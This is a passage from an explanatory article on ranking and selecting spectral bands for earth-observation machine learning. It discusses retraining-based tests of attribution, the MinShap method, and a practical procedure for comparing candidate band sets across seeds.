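Rankings can do better when the inputs overlap less. In *Data-Centric Machine Learning for Earth Observation*, removing the two top-ranked inputs, wind speed and wind direction, sharply reduced accuracy for air pollution. *Budgeted Subset Selection with a Transferable Learned Value Model* (2026) estimates the value of whole band sets. Its method beat evenly spaced hyperspectral bands by about one point of accuracy with four bands, but only tied with the best alternative with five or more.

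### Whether retraining is a fair test of an explanation

Retraining tests a band ranking on new networks, but the ranking describes the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model has the same architecture as the original but is not the same model. If accuracy falls when a network is retrained without a band, the original probably used that band. If accuracy doesn't fall, the ranking may be bad, or the new network may be relying on another band instead.

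Cai and colleagues argue that attribution reflects what a model has learned, which need not match the information in the data. They propose keeping the top-ranked inputs and updating only the network's final classification layer, so that the network can't learn to use inputs it previously ignored. On three small image datasets, this test ranked Integrated Gradients above simpler gradient methods, as theory suggests. They count this agreement in the test's favour, which is partly circular because they chose the test for agreeing with the expected order. On a transformer trained on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did no better than random. Nobody seems to have tried this version of the test on satellite bands.

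Full retraining is therefore a fair test of some claims but not others. Run A may rely on B12 more than on B5, and results from other networks can't refute that. But a recommendation to buy B12 instead of B5 is a prediction about networks that haven't been trained yet, and retraining tests it directly.

*MinShap* (2026) makes the same distinction between attribution and selection. A redundant input can still have a high Shapley value, so *MinShap* uses an input's smallest contribution instead of its average. In the three-band example from the first section, near-infrared gets 0.18 and red and short-wave infrared get 0.06 each, although short-wave infrared has a Shapley value well above red's. Two identical bands would both get zero, correctly, because either can be dropped, but dropping both would lose their information.

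### Choosing bands in practice

It's worth checking first whether to drop any bands. In the crop study, going from ten bands to five lowered mIoU by 0.005 to 0.021 with seven classes and by more with 18, a loss that may outweigh the storage saved.

A team that still wants a smaller set of bands can train at least five networks on all the bands with different seeds. It can then explain each network on validation data, using a replacement value other than zero, and explain one of them twice to see how much the scores vary by chance. The next step is to average the scores over the networks, once with their signs and once by magnitude. Bands that move across the cut-off from one network to another, or from one average to the other, should count as tied.

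The ranking then gives candidate band sets for retraining. When choosing five of ten bands, reasonable candidates are the top five, the bottom five, a set chosen by an expert and ten random sets. Training each set with three seeds takes 39 runs plus the original five, compared with 756 for all 252 possible sets. A control without any bands is also useful. *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard* (2026), which maps leached metals, includes a model that receives only the distance to the source. If such a model does nearly as well as the others, the band sets may perform similarly because location alone predicts the target.

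The best-scoring of 13 candidate sets tends to owe part of its lead to luck. With the seed-to-seed variation of the crop study, the best of 13 equally good sets would score about 0.004 mIoU above their average, more than half the gap between Run B's top five and bottom five. The winner therefore needs a second comparison against a few random sets, with new seeds and in a region or year not used in the ranking. If it no longer leads, the sets are interchangeable for this purpose, and the user can choose the one with the finest pixels or the cheapest data.
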